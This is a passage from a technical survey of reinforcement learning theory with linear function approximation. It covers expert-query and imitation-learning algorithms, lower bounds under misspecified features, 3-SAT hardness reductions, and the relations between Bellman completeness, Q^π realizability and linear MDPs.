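Access to an expert can remove the need for a gap. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, study a learner that sees rewards, can return to the state it has just left, and can ask an expert which action to take. They assume that the expert's *state*-value function, rather than Q*, lies in the span of the basis functions. The expert need not be optimal, and the learner only has to come within ε of the expert's performance.

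Their algorithm, DELPHI, tests optimistic weights in simulated episodes as TensorPlan does, but departs from it when no action in a state has a one-step error close to zero. TensorPlan then has to multiply the errors of all A actions together, while DELPHI asks the expert. The correct weights must give the expert's action an error of zero, which is a single linear equation:

expected reward + θ · (average basis functions of the next state − basis functions of the current state) = 0.

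In the worn machine example from the discussion of TensorPlan, the errors were 1 − 0.2v for running the machine and 6 − 0.8v for repairing it. Suppose v can be at most 10. The optimistic guess of v = 10 gives errors of −1 and −2. Neither error is zero, so DELPHI queries the expert. If the expert repairs the machine, the learner gets the equation 6 − 0.8v = 0, so v = 7.5. If the expert never repairs it, the learner instead gets 1 − 0.2v = 0 and settles for the lower value, v = 5.

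The current weights satisfy all earlier equations but violate the new one, so each question yields an equation that does not follow from the earlier ones. Without noise, d + 1 questions are therefore enough. For 50 basis functions and five actions, that is 51 questions, compared with TensorPlan's limit of 3.5 × 10⁸ failed tests. With noise, DELPHI needs on the order of d log(B/ε) questions and about d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ samples of its own, where B limits the length of the weight vector. Its computing time is also polynomial.

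The number of questions does not grow with the horizon, as it did in earlier methods that relied on the expert alone. Amortila and colleagues also prove that a learner with a polynomial number of samples needs at least about √d questions, so the best possible number lies between √d and d, up to logarithmic factors. If the expert's action values, rather than its state values, lie in the span, their extension of DELPHI requires deterministic transitions.

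### Learning from an expert without rewards

The newest result, from July 2026, is about imitation learning, in which the learner must match the expert's total reward but sees only states and the expert's actions, not the rewards. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) assume that a known class of functions contains the expert's *action*-value function, Q^E. Q^E equals Q* only when the expert is optimal, and the class need not consist of weighted sums of basis functions.

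Their algorithm, OVI, relies on a standard identity. The learner's total loss relative to the expert is the sum, over all steps, of the average of

Q^E(s, expert's action) − Q^E(s, learner's action),

where s follows the distribution of states that the *learner* visits. Recordings of the expert show its actions in other states. OVI therefore asks the expert for actions along the learner's own path. It works forward from the first step. At each step, it looks for a policy such that no function in the class ranks the expert's actions much higher, on average, than the learner's. Since Q^E is in the class, the true loss at that step must also be small.

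For a finite class of M functions, OVI needs about

H⁵R⁴ log(A) log(M)/ε⁴

questions, up to logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible total reward. The result extends to infinite classes, and if the class is convex, as with weighted sums of bounded length, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε².

Recordings alone are not enough under the same assumption. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with a class of only two functions, where any learner needs recorded episodes in proportion to the number of states divided by ε. The experts in these problems are optimal, so the class contains Q*.

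In another construction, with three states, learners that derive their action probabilities from functions in the class lose at least 1/4 even with unlimited recordings of the expert. The expert may always take the same one of two actions with equal value. A learner that has only the values will sometimes take the other action and reach a state that never appears in the recordings. Recordings are enough if the learner can represent the expert's *policy*, because it can then copy the expert's actions.

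The paper also compares OVI with three other methods on four standard control tasks. The expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Each method received 10 expert episodes or 10 rounds of queries to the expert, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Methods that copy the expert's actions did well with 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank, whether or not they could query the expert. OVI performed best at every size. These results agree with the theory, but small networks are only a stand-in for a class that contains Q^E and not the expert's policy. The experiments also used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem does not cover.

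The table lists the results by type of access. "Polynomial" refers to the number of samples or questions.

| Access | Function assumed representable | Extra assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, H steps | Action values of every policy | Evenly spread data | On the order of (d/2)^H samples in the worst case |
| Fixed data, discounted | Q* | Best data set chosen in advance, exact observations | Exponential in d for γ near 1 |
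| Online, same discounted problems | Q* | Exact observations | d + 1 observations for vectors with d entries |
| Online episodes | Q* | Constant gap | Exponential in the smaller of d and H |
| Restarts within an episode | Q* | Known gap Δ | About d²H⁷/ε² samples and at most d²H⁵/Δ² restarts |
| Generative model | Q* | Gap | Polynomial |
| Restarts and expert answers | Expert's state values | None on the transitions | About d log(B/ε) questions, polynomial samples |
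| Expert recordings, no rewards | Expert's action values | None | Proportional to the number of states in the worst case |
| Expert answers on the learner's path, no rewards | Expert's action values | None | Polynomial |

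## When Q* is only close to the span

Basis functions seldom reproduce Q* exactly. More often, some weighted sum of them is within a small error ε of Q* at every state and action. A learner that knew those weights and acted greedily on the resulting values would lose at most 2εH in an episode of H steps, by the argument of Singh and Yee. But Weisz and colleagues proved that when outcomes are random, finding the weights can take exponentially many samples even if ε is zero. The effect of a small error is therefore easiest to see in problems that are tractable with an exact basis, such as deterministic systems and single-step problems.

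### A tree with one rewarding leaf

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, constructed a deterministic problem in which a small error makes learning exponentially hard. The states form a binary tree with H levels. Each episode starts at the root, and the learner goes left or right until it reaches one of the 2^(H−1) leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The learner knows everything about the tree except which leaf has the reward.

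At each level, Q* is 1 for the single action on the path to the rewarding leaf and 0 for all other actions. The basis again uses nearly perpendicular vectors, one of length 1 for each state, with no two overlapping by more than ε. For going left, the state's vector gives the values of the first half of the basis functions, and the second half are zero. For going right, the two halves are swapped.

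If the weights at each level equal the basis functions of the action on the path, the fitted value of that action is exactly 1. The fitted value is 0 for every action in the opposite direction and between −ε and ε for actions in the same direction in other states, so Q* is within ε of the span. The action values of every policy are also within ε of the span. They are zero off the path, and on the path they equal the policy's chance of going on to the rewarding leaf, so multiplying the weights at each level by that chance gives a fit within ε.

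This construction needs about 11H/ε² basis functions, with separate weights at each level. For H = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is 55,452 basis functions for a tree with 5.6 × 10¹⁴ leaves.

The weights above also give an optimal greedy policy, since they assign 1 to the correct action on the path and 0 to the alternative. But the vectors do not depend on which leaf has the reward, so they don't help the learner find it. Each episode tests one leaf, and a reward of 0 rules out only that leaf. Until the learner finds the reward, every episode returns 0, so it might as well try leaves from a fixed list. A list of m leaves contains a randomly chosen rewarded leaf with probability m/2^(H−1). To succeed with probability 0.9 whichever leaf has the reward, the learner therefore needs about 0.9 × 2^(H−1) episodes, or 5 × 10¹⁴ in this example. With an exact basis of the same size, OCP would fail in at most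 2.8 million episodes.

If the tree is large enough, the lower bound is of order

min(2^H, e^(dε²/16)).

Learning therefore becomes exponential in H when ε reaches the order of √(H/d). With 55,452 basis functions, the second term is about 10¹⁵ at an error of 0.1, 5,800 at 0.05 and 1.4 at 0.01.

A basis that represents the optimal decisions exactly, but not their values, can be even less useful. Du, Kakade and colleagues use a single basis function that equals 1 for going left and −1 for going right, with a separate weight at each level. The signs of the weights can encode the path to any leaf, so the greedy policy can be optimal, but the learner still has to search the leaves to find the right one.

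### When a small error carries no information

Random vectors satisfy the conditions of this construction with probability at least 1/2. Du, Kakade and colleagues conclude that their examples are not pathological, because almost any choice of basis functions makes the tree hard. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, instead conclude from the same fact that basis functions that can be produced without any knowledge of the rewards cannot help to find the rewards, however small the error.

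Van Roy and Dong study the one-step version, in which the learner chooses among n actions and observes their rewards without noise. They assume that these rewards, which are the only values in the problem, are within ε of the span. The lower bound applies when ε√d is at least √(8 ln n). For a tolerance of 1/4, efficient learning is possible when ε√d is at most 1/100. In the tree with 50 levels, ε√d is 23.5. An error of 0.1 with 55,452 basis functions therefore does not show that the basis is useful, because random basis functions achieve it too. Five random basis functions could not achieve that error with many actions.

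The learner keeps every weight vector that fits the observations closely enough, then tries the action whose predicted value varies most across these vectors. With 50 basis functions and an error of 0.001, it finds an action whose value is within 0.08 of the best in fewer than 1,500 trials.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives sharper bounds under the same assumption. Its learner comes within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best reward after at most 4d log log d + 16 queries. In the example with 50 basis functions, the loss is at most about 0.022 after fewer than 290 queries.

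They also prove that a loss close to ε itself can be very expensive. For any tolerance δ above ε, there are basis functions for which the learner needs at least

½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²))

queries. The table applies both results to 1,001 basis functions.

| Loss that the learner accepts | Queries |
|---|---|
| 2ε | At least 1.9 × 10¹³ in the worst case |
| 3ε | At least 540,000 in the worst case |
| 4ε | At least 1,200 in the worst case |
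| 92ε | At most 7,755 for any basis |

### Where the factor √d comes from

Suppose there are 100 basis functions, the error ε is 0.01, and the learner queries 100 actions. Each of these actions has one basis function equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so each query measures one weight. At two other actions, b and c, all the basis functions equal 0.1 and −0.1 respectively.

Suppose the weights that best approximate the rewards are all −0.009. Action b is then worth 100 × 0.1 × (−0.009) = −0.09, and action c is worth 0.09. But each queried action earns 0.01 more than the weighted sum, so the learner observes 0.001 instead of −0.009. It sets every weight to 0.001 and predicts 0.01 for b and −0.01 for c. It therefore chooses b and earns 0.18 less than it would with c, a loss of 18ε.

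Every reward is within 0.01 of the weighted sum. But the prediction for b adds up 100 of these errors, each multiplied by 0.1, so it is off by 0.1, or √100 × ε. The prediction for c is off by the same amount in the other direction, so the possible loss is about twice as large.

A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. An error of ε in each reward changes the prediction by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz on the design of experiments guarantees that some choice of queries keeps this sum to at most √d for every action. Lattimore and colleagues accept √(2d) instead, which allows a much shorter list of queries.

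In ordinary regression, the average squared error is of order d/n, and an inexact basis adds only a term of order ε², which is not multiplied by d. A rare input with a large error hardly affects that average, but a learner that takes the action with the highest predicted value is likely to choose such an input.

The factor √d can disappear when only a few weights are nonzero. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, note that earlier methods using polynomially many samples reach a loss of order ε√d at best. They show that in one-step problems, polynomially many samples can reduce the loss to order ε if the number of nonzero weights is constant. Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, ask whether the same holds over many steps when Q* is close to a sparse weighted sum. They find that neither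 the standard method of working backwards with the Bellman equation nor an existing method that optimistically eliminates value functions achieves the best possible guarantee.

### Many steps with a simulator

Lattimore and colleagues extend their result to discounted problems with a generative model, assuming that the action values of every policy, not only Q*, are within ε of the span. The learner first selects a small set of informative state-action pairs. It then runs approximate policy iteration, fitting each policy's weights to average total rewards from simulations that start at these pairs.

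The loss is at most of order

ε√d/(1 − γ)²,

and the number of samples is about d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithmic factors. Neither depends on the number of states. The labels come from simulated rewards and contain no fitted values, so the factor √d does not multiply from one step to the next as it did in LSVI.

The guarantee still requires a very accurate basis. With 50 basis functions, γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 74,000ε on the loss. The total reward cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0003. Lattimore and colleagues believe that no method can improve the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

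This result is consistent with the tree example, where the values of every policy are also nearly linear. A loss of order ε√d would be about 23.5 there, but the best possible reward is 1, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

### OCP with disjoint sets

In deterministic systems, Wen and Van Roy extended OCP's guarantee to state aggregation, assuming only that Q* is within ε of the span. State aggregation uses one weight for each of K disjoint sets of state-action pairs, where K is the total number of sets across all steps. Under this assumption, OCP's return falls short of optimal by more than 2εH(H + 1) in at most K episodes.

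Two values of Q* in the same set differ by at most 2ε, because both are within ε of the same weight. OCP's upper bound for a set starts at infinity. Once it is finite, it is within 2ε of Q* at the last step, within 4ε one step earlier, and within 2εn when n steps remain. If OCP prefers a worse action, it loses at most twice this error, or 4εn. Adding up these losses over the episode gives

4ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = 2εH(H + 1).

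Any episode that includes an action with an infinite upper bound makes at least one more bound finite, so at most K such episodes can occur.

For H = 50 and ε = 0.001, the permitted loss is 5.1. In an episode where the new constraints rule out none of the remaining candidates, the bound falls to 6εH, or 0.3. If every episode starts in the same state, this smaller bound also holds for all later episodes.

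The loss has no √K factor because an observation affects only predictions for its own set, so errors from different sets cannot add up in a single prediction the way they did for action b. Using smaller sets can reduce ε, but it increases K and so the number of episodes that may go badly. Wen and Van Roy suggest choosing K to minimise a bound on the total regret.

### A general basis and the suboptimality gap

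Wen and Van Roy left open the case of a general inexact basis. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020) solved it in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* for problems in which the suboptimality gap Δ is large enough compared with the approximation error ε. They assume that Q* is within ε of the class of candidate functions and that every episode starts in the same state, but they assume nothing about the values of other policies.

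For a linear basis, their algorithm evaluates a state as follows.

1. For each action, check whether the existing labels determine its value well enough. If φ is the action's vector of basis functions, the test is φᵀC⁻¹φ ≤ 1, where C is the sum of φφᵀ over all labelled pairs plus Δ²/16 times the identity matrix.
2. If the action passes, predict its value by least squares.
3. If it fails, take the action and evaluate the next state in the same way. The reward plus the value of that state becomes a new label.
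4. Choose the action with the highest value, take it, and evaluate the state it leads to. Return the reward plus that state's value.

Since the system is deterministic, the learner can return to any earlier state by starting a new episode and repeating the actions that led there.

The algorithm uses least-squares predictions only to rank actions, not as labels. At the last step, the labels are exact rewards. If the ranking is correct, the algorithm returns exactly V*, so the labels one step earlier are also exact. The approximation error therefore does not accumulate over the horizon.

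The ranking is correct if every prediction is within Δ/2 of Q*. With N labels, the prediction error is at most

ε√N + ε + Δ/4,

where the last term comes from the multiple of the identity matrix. If the basis vectors and weight vectors have length at most 1, N is at most 2d log₂(16/Δ²). With 50 basis functions and a gap of 0.5, this is 600 labels, and the algorithm finds an optimal policy if ε is below about 0.005. For a horizon of 50 or 5,000 steps, the permitted error is the same.

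For general classes of functions, the condition is

Δ ≥ 6√2 ε√D,

where D is the version of the eluder dimension that ignores differences below Δ/4. The number of episodes is of order D, which Wen and Van Roy's lower bound shows no method can improve in general. This version assumes a subroutine that finds the action with the most uncertain value, and such a subroutine may be hard to compute.

Du, Lee and colleagues also allow random rewards, using a number of episodes polynomial in D, H and 1/Δ. This is consistent with the exponential bound for exact bases, because 1/Δ grows exponentially with H in the construction used to prove that bound.

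### Why the threshold is sharp

The tree shows that no method that uses polynomially many episodes can tolerate a much larger error. Its gap is 1, the largest possible when total reward lies between 0 and 1. Du, Lee and colleagues give each level its own block of basis functions so that one weight vector works for the whole tree. They also limit choices to the first C levels and add H − C levels without any. The error is then of order C/√d, and learning takes on the order of 2^C episodes.

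2^C is polynomial in d and H only if C grows at most logarithmically. When the gap is 1, a polynomial method can therefore tolerate an error of at most 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The eluder dimension of a linear class is d up to a logarithmic factor, so the algorithm's condition allows an error of the same order.

The threshold scales with d in the same way in both results, but the constants differ greatly. In this construction, a tree with 20 levels and an error of 0.1 needs about 444,000 basis functions, and learning it takes about 470,000 episodes. With that many basis functions and a gap of 1, the algorithm's guarantee applies only to errors below about 0.00013. For errors between 0.00013 and 0.1, the tree gives weaker lower bounds and the algorithm has no guarantee.

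## Problems that need few samples but too much computation

A learner can have enough data to determine a good policy but no practical way to compute it. OCP avoids this problem when its basis is linear, because its search is then a linear program. TensorPlan left the question of computing time open, and two papers led by Daniel Kane later gave a largely negative answer. Even if Q* and V* are both linear and polynomially many samples are enough, no algorithm finds a good policy in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

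### Few samples when Q* and V* are both linear

*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) assumes that Q* is linear in basis functions φ with weights w, and that V* is linear in basis functions ψ with weights θ. Each step of the episode has its own weights. V* is the highest Q* in each state, and assuming that it is also linear makes the Bellman equation linear in the unknown weights, even when transitions are random.

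Suppose the owner of the worn machine knows that a sound machine is worth 10. The owner can then work out from data on repairs that a repair is worth 6 + 0.2v, where v is the value of a worn machine. If the learner has to compute v as the higher of two fitted action values, this equation has a kink where the better action changes. If v has its own weights, the equation is linear however many next states are possible.

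As a result, a learner can use data from one policy to test every candidate pair (w, θ) at once. The one-step error of a candidate is its value for the action taken, minus the reward, minus its value for the next state. The average of this error over one policy's episodes is linear in the candidate's weights. A learner that knew these averages exactly could proceed as follows.

1. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that predicts the highest value for the starting state.
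2. Play its greedy policy and measure the average one-step error at every step of the episode.
3. If all these errors are zero, keep the policy. Otherwise, remove every candidate that the new averages contradict and start again.

As with TensorPlan, a policy that passes is optimal. Each failure gives a linear equation that does not follow from the earlier ones. With 50 basis functions for Q* and 50 for V*, each step can give at most 100 such equations, so at most 5,000 policies can fail when episodes last 50 steps. Noise increases the number of episodes needed, but the total remains polynomial for any number of actions.

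This method needs the basis functions of all states and actions in advance. According to Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a sample-efficient algorithm needs either this knowledge or a small number of actions, because exponential lower bounds on samples apply otherwise.

### The search over consistent weights

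The first step, choosing the most optimistic candidate, is the computationally hard one. A candidate is admissible only if, in every state, its value for the state equals its highest action value. For the worn machine, one admissible candidate gives 5 for running, 2 for repairing and 5 for the state. Another gives 2, 5 and 5. Their average gives 3.5, 3.5 and 5, which is not admissible because the highest action value is 3.5 and the state's value is 5.

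The admissible candidates therefore do not form a convex set, so linear programming does not apply directly. If we decide in advance which action is best in each state, the remaining conditions are linear. But with two actions and 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to choose those actions. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) describes methods of this type as computationally intractable even in the linear case, because each round requires solving a complex nonconvex problem.

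This shows only that the obvious search is slow. Ruling out every fast algorithm requires showing that a fast learner would also solve another problem that computer scientists believe is hard.

### A formula as a decision problem

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Checking whether an assignment works is easy, but no known algorithm quickly finds such an assignment whenever one exists.

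Take a formula with three variables and five clauses, where a clause with two variables can repeat one of them to make three:

(x or y or z), (not x or y), (x or not y), (not y or not z), (y or not z).

The formula's only solution is x true, y true and z false. In the corresponding MDP, every state has an assignment, and the episode starts with all variables false. The actions flip the variables in the first clause that is false under the current assignment.

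| x, y, z | Wrong variables | First false clause | Flips that help | Flips that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F, F | 2 | x or y or z | x, y | z |
| T, F, F | 1 | not x or y | y | x |
| F, T, F | 1 | x or not y | x | y |
| F, F, T | 3 | y or not z | y, z | none |
| F, T, T | 2 | x or not y | x | y |
| T, F, T | 2 | not x or y | y | x |
| T, T, T | 1 | not y or not z | z | y |

At least one available flip always moves the current assignment closer to the solution. The solution makes the clause true and the current assignment makes it false, so they must disagree on at least one of the clause's variables.

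An episode ends when the learner reaches the solution or after H flips. Only then can it receive a reward, which is 1 with probability

(1 − (l + δ)/(H + v))^r

and 0 otherwise. Here l is the number of flips so far, δ is the number of variables that are still wrong, v is the number of variables, and r is a parameter of the construction, with H = v^r. For the toy formula with r = 2, H is 9. The shortest route to the solution takes two flips and earns (10/12)², or 0.69 on average. A learner that never finds the solution earns at most (2/12)², or 0.03.

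The same expression gives V* in every state. A helpful flip adds one to l and subtracts one from δ, which leaves the value unchanged, while a harmful flip lowers the value.

To see that V* is linear, write true as +1 and false as −1, and let a, b and c be the solution's values for x, y and z. The number of wrong variables is then (3 − ax − by − cz)/2, and

V* = (10.5 − l + (ax + by + cz)/2)² / 144.

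Expanding the square gives a sum of known quantities multiplied by 1, a, b, c, ab, ac and bc. These seven numbers are the weights, and the known quantities are the basis functions, which depend only on l and the current assignment. The same weights work for Q*, because each flip is deterministic and earns no reward before the end. In general, at most about 2v^r weights are needed. If a formula has no solution, all rewards and weights are zero.

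In the earlier lower bounds, the planner lacked information. Here, someone who knows the formula and has unlimited computing time could find the solution without seeing any rewards.

### How a fast learner would solve the formula

Suppose a fast learner exists for such problems. To solve a formula, we run the learner and answer its queries ourselves. We can compute the next state and the basis functions from the formula. If the learner reaches an assignment that makes every clause true, that assignment is the solution and we stop.

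The only answer we cannot compute is the reward at the last step when the assignment is still wrong, because the probability that it is nonzero depends on the solution, so we always answer 0. For a large formula, this probability is at most v^(r−r²), so a learner that makes far fewer than v^(r²−r) queries would almost certainly see only zeros on the real problem too. In the proof, a learner that succeeds with probability 9/10 on the real problem succeeds with probability at least 7/8 on our imitation.

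The learner then returns a sequence of flips. For large formulas, the optimum is at least 1/2, and a sequence that does not find the solution earns less than 1/4. A sequence whose expected reward is within 1/4 of the optimum must therefore end at the solution. We check the final assignment and answer yes or no.

As in the construction of Weisz and colleagues, the difficulty comes from the random last reward. An algorithm that observed exact mean rewards could work out the number of wrong variables and, after a few queries, the solution. The result therefore does not conflict with OCP's guarantee.

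The formulas in this reduction have at most one solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1985 that a fast randomised algorithm for such formulas would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. A polynomial-time learner would therefore imply that NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time, erring only when the correct answer is "yes". Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. The result holds even with two actions, because two successive yes-or-no choices can replace a choice among three flips.

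The reduction is informative only for enormous problems. With the parameters in the proof, a learner whose running time is proportional to d would solve formulas with v variables in time of order v²⁴. Ignoring constants, this is faster than trying all 2^v assignments only when v is above about 180, and the MDP then has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ basis functions.

### From quasi-polynomial to exponential time

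Bounding how much time a learner needs requires a stronger assumption than NP ≠ RP. The randomised exponential time hypothesis (rETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). Under this hypothesis, the 2022 construction gives a lower bound of about d^(log d/log log d), up to a constant in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

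The bound stops there because the last reward is not rare enough. A larger r makes that reward rarer but also increases the number of basis functions. A reward that fell exponentially with the number of flips and wrong variables would be rare enough, but a small set of weights could not represent it.

In 2023, Kane and colleagues solved this by dividing the search into rounds. In each round, the learner may flip each variable at most once. The chance of a final reward is a product of one factor per round, and each factor shrinks as the learner flips more variables in that round. The state records what happened in finished rounds, so the basis functions can include the factors for those rounds. An optimal learner corrects every variable it still can in the current round and the rest in the next, so only those two rounds' factors depend on the solution. Each is a low-degree polynomial, so about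 2v⁴ basis functions are enough.

A learner that never flipped a variable would keep every factor at 1, so the construction forces it to flip some. Each round begins with false clauses whose variables the learner has not yet used, and the learner must flip a variable in each clause it sees. To guarantee enough such clauses, the proof uses formulas in which every variable appears in only a few clauses. Each formula also either has a solution or has at least a fixed fraction of its clauses false under every assignment. If the learner reduces the share of false clauses below that fraction, the episode ends early, since a solution must then exist. Otherwise, about v³ rounds of forced flips reduce the final reward to order e^(−cv), for some constant c.

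Under rETH, it follows that no randomised algorithm can solve all such problems with three actions in less than about

exp(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)))

steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ignoring those factors and constants, exp(d^(1/4)) is only about 22,000 for 10,000 basis functions, but about 3 × 10⁴³ for 100 million.

The best known algorithms take about exp(min(d, √H)) steps, so the problem is easy if either d or H is a small constant. A second version of the construction nearly matches the √H term, but it needs at least H^(log H) basis functions. Kane and colleagues left open whether polynomially many would be enough.

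### When the values of some policies are linear

Efficient computation is possible with a generative model if the action values of every policy lie in the span of the basis functions. Karimi and Tan ask whether it is still possible when this holds only for every policy in a given class, a condition they call partial q^π-realizability. The learner only has to come within ε of the best policy in the class. They consider two classes, the greedy policies and the softmax policies for all weighted sums of a second set of basis functions.

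In the MDP, each action sets one variable of a formula to true or false, and the final reward is the fraction of clauses that are true. The second set of basis functions depends only on the step and the action, so a greedy policy gives each variable the same value in every state and therefore corresponds to one assignment.

The first set of basis functions counts the clauses that are already true and, after removing the variables already set, the remaining clauses of each kind. A fixed policy makes each remaining clause either true or false, whatever the earlier choices were, so the policy's action values are a weighted sum of these counts, with weights of 0 or 1. For n variables, there are on the order of n³ basis functions.

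Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, even for formulas with a solution, no polynomial-time algorithm can always make more than 7/8 of the clauses true unless P = NP. A policy within 0.05 of the best would make at least 95 per cent of them true, so finding one is NP-hard. Softmax policies choose at random, so the weights become probabilities between 0 and 1. If each variable appears in only a few clauses, a single choice hardly changes the reward, so one run of a good softmax policy will probably produce a good assignment. Under rETH, this gives a lower bound of exp(d^(1/3)), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

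Karimi and Tan place their assumption between linear Q* and linear action values for all policies. In their construction, however, Q* itself need not lie in the span. Consider the formula

(x or y or z), (x or not y or not z), (not x or y or z), (not x or y or not z).

After the learner has set x and y, the situation is as follows.

| x, y | Clauses already true | Remaining clauses | Best final fraction |
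|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 3 | z | 1 |
| F, T | 3 | not z | 1 |
| T, T | 4 | none | 1 |
| T, F | 2 | z, not z | 3/4 |

The counts in the last row equal the first row's plus the second's minus the third's. Any weighted sum that gives 1 in the first three rows therefore gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the last, where the true value is 3/4. An optimal policy chooses z according to x and y, which no greedy policy in the class can do.

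If Q* were in the span, OCP would solve these problems in polynomial time, since their transitions and rewards are deterministic. The result therefore shows that linear values for a large class of policies are not enough on their own, but it does not show that a problem with linear Q* stays hard when the values of many other policies are also linear. The construction also needs different basis functions for the policies and for their values, and Karimi and Tan leave open the case where both use the same set.

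### What fast algorithms could still do

All these results depend on unproved conjectures, unlike the lower bounds on samples, which hold for a learner with unlimited computing power.

| Result | What is linear | Conjecture | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Q* and V* | NP ≠ RP | Polynomial in d |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Q* and V* | rETH | About d^(log d/log log d) |
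| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | Q* and V* | rETH | About exp(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4))) |
| Karimi and Tan, greedy class | Values of policies in the class | P ≠ NP | Polynomial in d and H |
| Karimi and Tan, softmax class | Values of policies in the class | rETH | About exp(d^(1/3)) |

These hardness results are also worst-case. An algorithm could be fast on every problem that arises in practice and still fail on MDPs built from difficult formulas. A large gap between the best action and the rest can make computation easy. In the 2022 construction, that gap becomes tiny near the end of an episode, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in one over the gap would not contradict the theorem.

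Under some stronger assumptions, the only evidence that the problem is hard is that nobody has found a fast general algorithm. Ke and colleagues report that when every policy's action values are linear, the earlier online methods that use polynomially many samples require either an intractable optimisation or a classification subroutine that could itself be NP-hard. Mhammedi and colleagues describe a similar gap between sample efficiency and computational efficiency under linear Bellman completeness. Each paper closes this gap for deterministic transitions, even when rewards and starting states are random.

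## Stronger assumptions that make learning efficient when transitions are deterministic

When transitions are deterministic but rewards are noisy, a linear Q* no longer guarantees efficient learning. One noisy reward can make OCP discard the correct weights, and Weisz and colleagues' hypercube construction shows that every planner needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Two stronger assumptions restore efficiency. Under linear Bellman completeness, the labels that value iteration fits stay in the span of the basis functions. Linear Q^π realizability ensures the same for policy iteration.

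### Completeness, Q^π realizability and linear MDPs

Under linear Bellman completeness, for any weights θ′ at step h + 1 there are weights θ at step h such that

θ · φ_h(s,a) = E[max θ′ · φ_{h+1}(s′,a′)] for every state s and action a,

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The expected reward at each step must also be a weighted sum of the basis functions. It follows, working backwards from the last step, that Q* is linear.

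Linear Q^π realizability requires that, for every policy π and every step, there are feature weights that reproduce Q^π exactly. Since the optimal policy is one of these policies, Q* is also linear in the features.

A linear MDP satisfies both conditions. As Belomestny and colleagues define it, its rewards are linear and its transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)μ_d(s′)

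for some unknown functions μ. The expected next value of *any* function of the state is then a weighted sum of the basis functions, whether or not that function is itself linear.

A two-step problem shows how these assumptions differ. The agent first moves to a left or right room, which earns 0. In either room, it can then press a button to earn 1 or wait and earn 0. Let the first basis function be 1 for both moves and for pressing, and 0 for waiting. The table compares this basis with some others. In every row, Q* is linear in the basis functions.

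| Actions in each room | Basis functions | Completeness | Every Q^π linear | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press or wait | The first one | Yes | No | No |
| Press or wait | The first one, plus one that marks pressing on the left | No | No | No |
| Press | The first one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Press | One for both moves, one for pressing on the left, one for pressing on the right | No | Yes | No |
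| Either | One for each state and action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, any weight gives both rooms the same highest value, so both moves get the same label, which the basis can fit. But if a policy presses only on the left, the left move is worth 1 and the right move is worth 0. The basis cannot fit these values because it represents both moves identically.

The second row adds a basis function, and completeness fails. A weighted sum that uses only the new function gives the left room a value of 1 and the right room a value of 0. The two moves then need different labels, but each basis function has the same value for both moves.

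With only one action in each room, every policy earns 1, so every Q^π is linear in each of these bases. The fourth row has the vectors (1,0,0) for both moves, (0,1,0) for pressing on the left and (0,0,1) for pressing on the right. Ke and colleagues use the same four vectors in an example that satisfies Q^π realizability but not completeness. The two-state problem in which fitted value iteration diverged is another such example, because its only policy has value zero.

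Adding basis functions preserves Q^π realizability, since the learner can give the new ones zero weight, but it can break completeness. Completeness also covers weighted sums that are not the value of any policy, and each new basis function adds more of them. Ke and colleagues, who credit this observation to *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, see it as a serious drawback in practice, where function approximators are large and selecting features may be infeasible.

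Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* that neither assumption implies the other. They also give a chain that needs far fewer basis functions for completeness than for a linear MDP. The agent starts in the middle, with N states on either side and just enough time to reach a reward at one end. One basis function marks the next step along the direct route to the right, and the other does the same for the left. These two functions are enough for completeness at any N, but a linear MDP needs more as N grows because the rank of the transition matrix grows with N.

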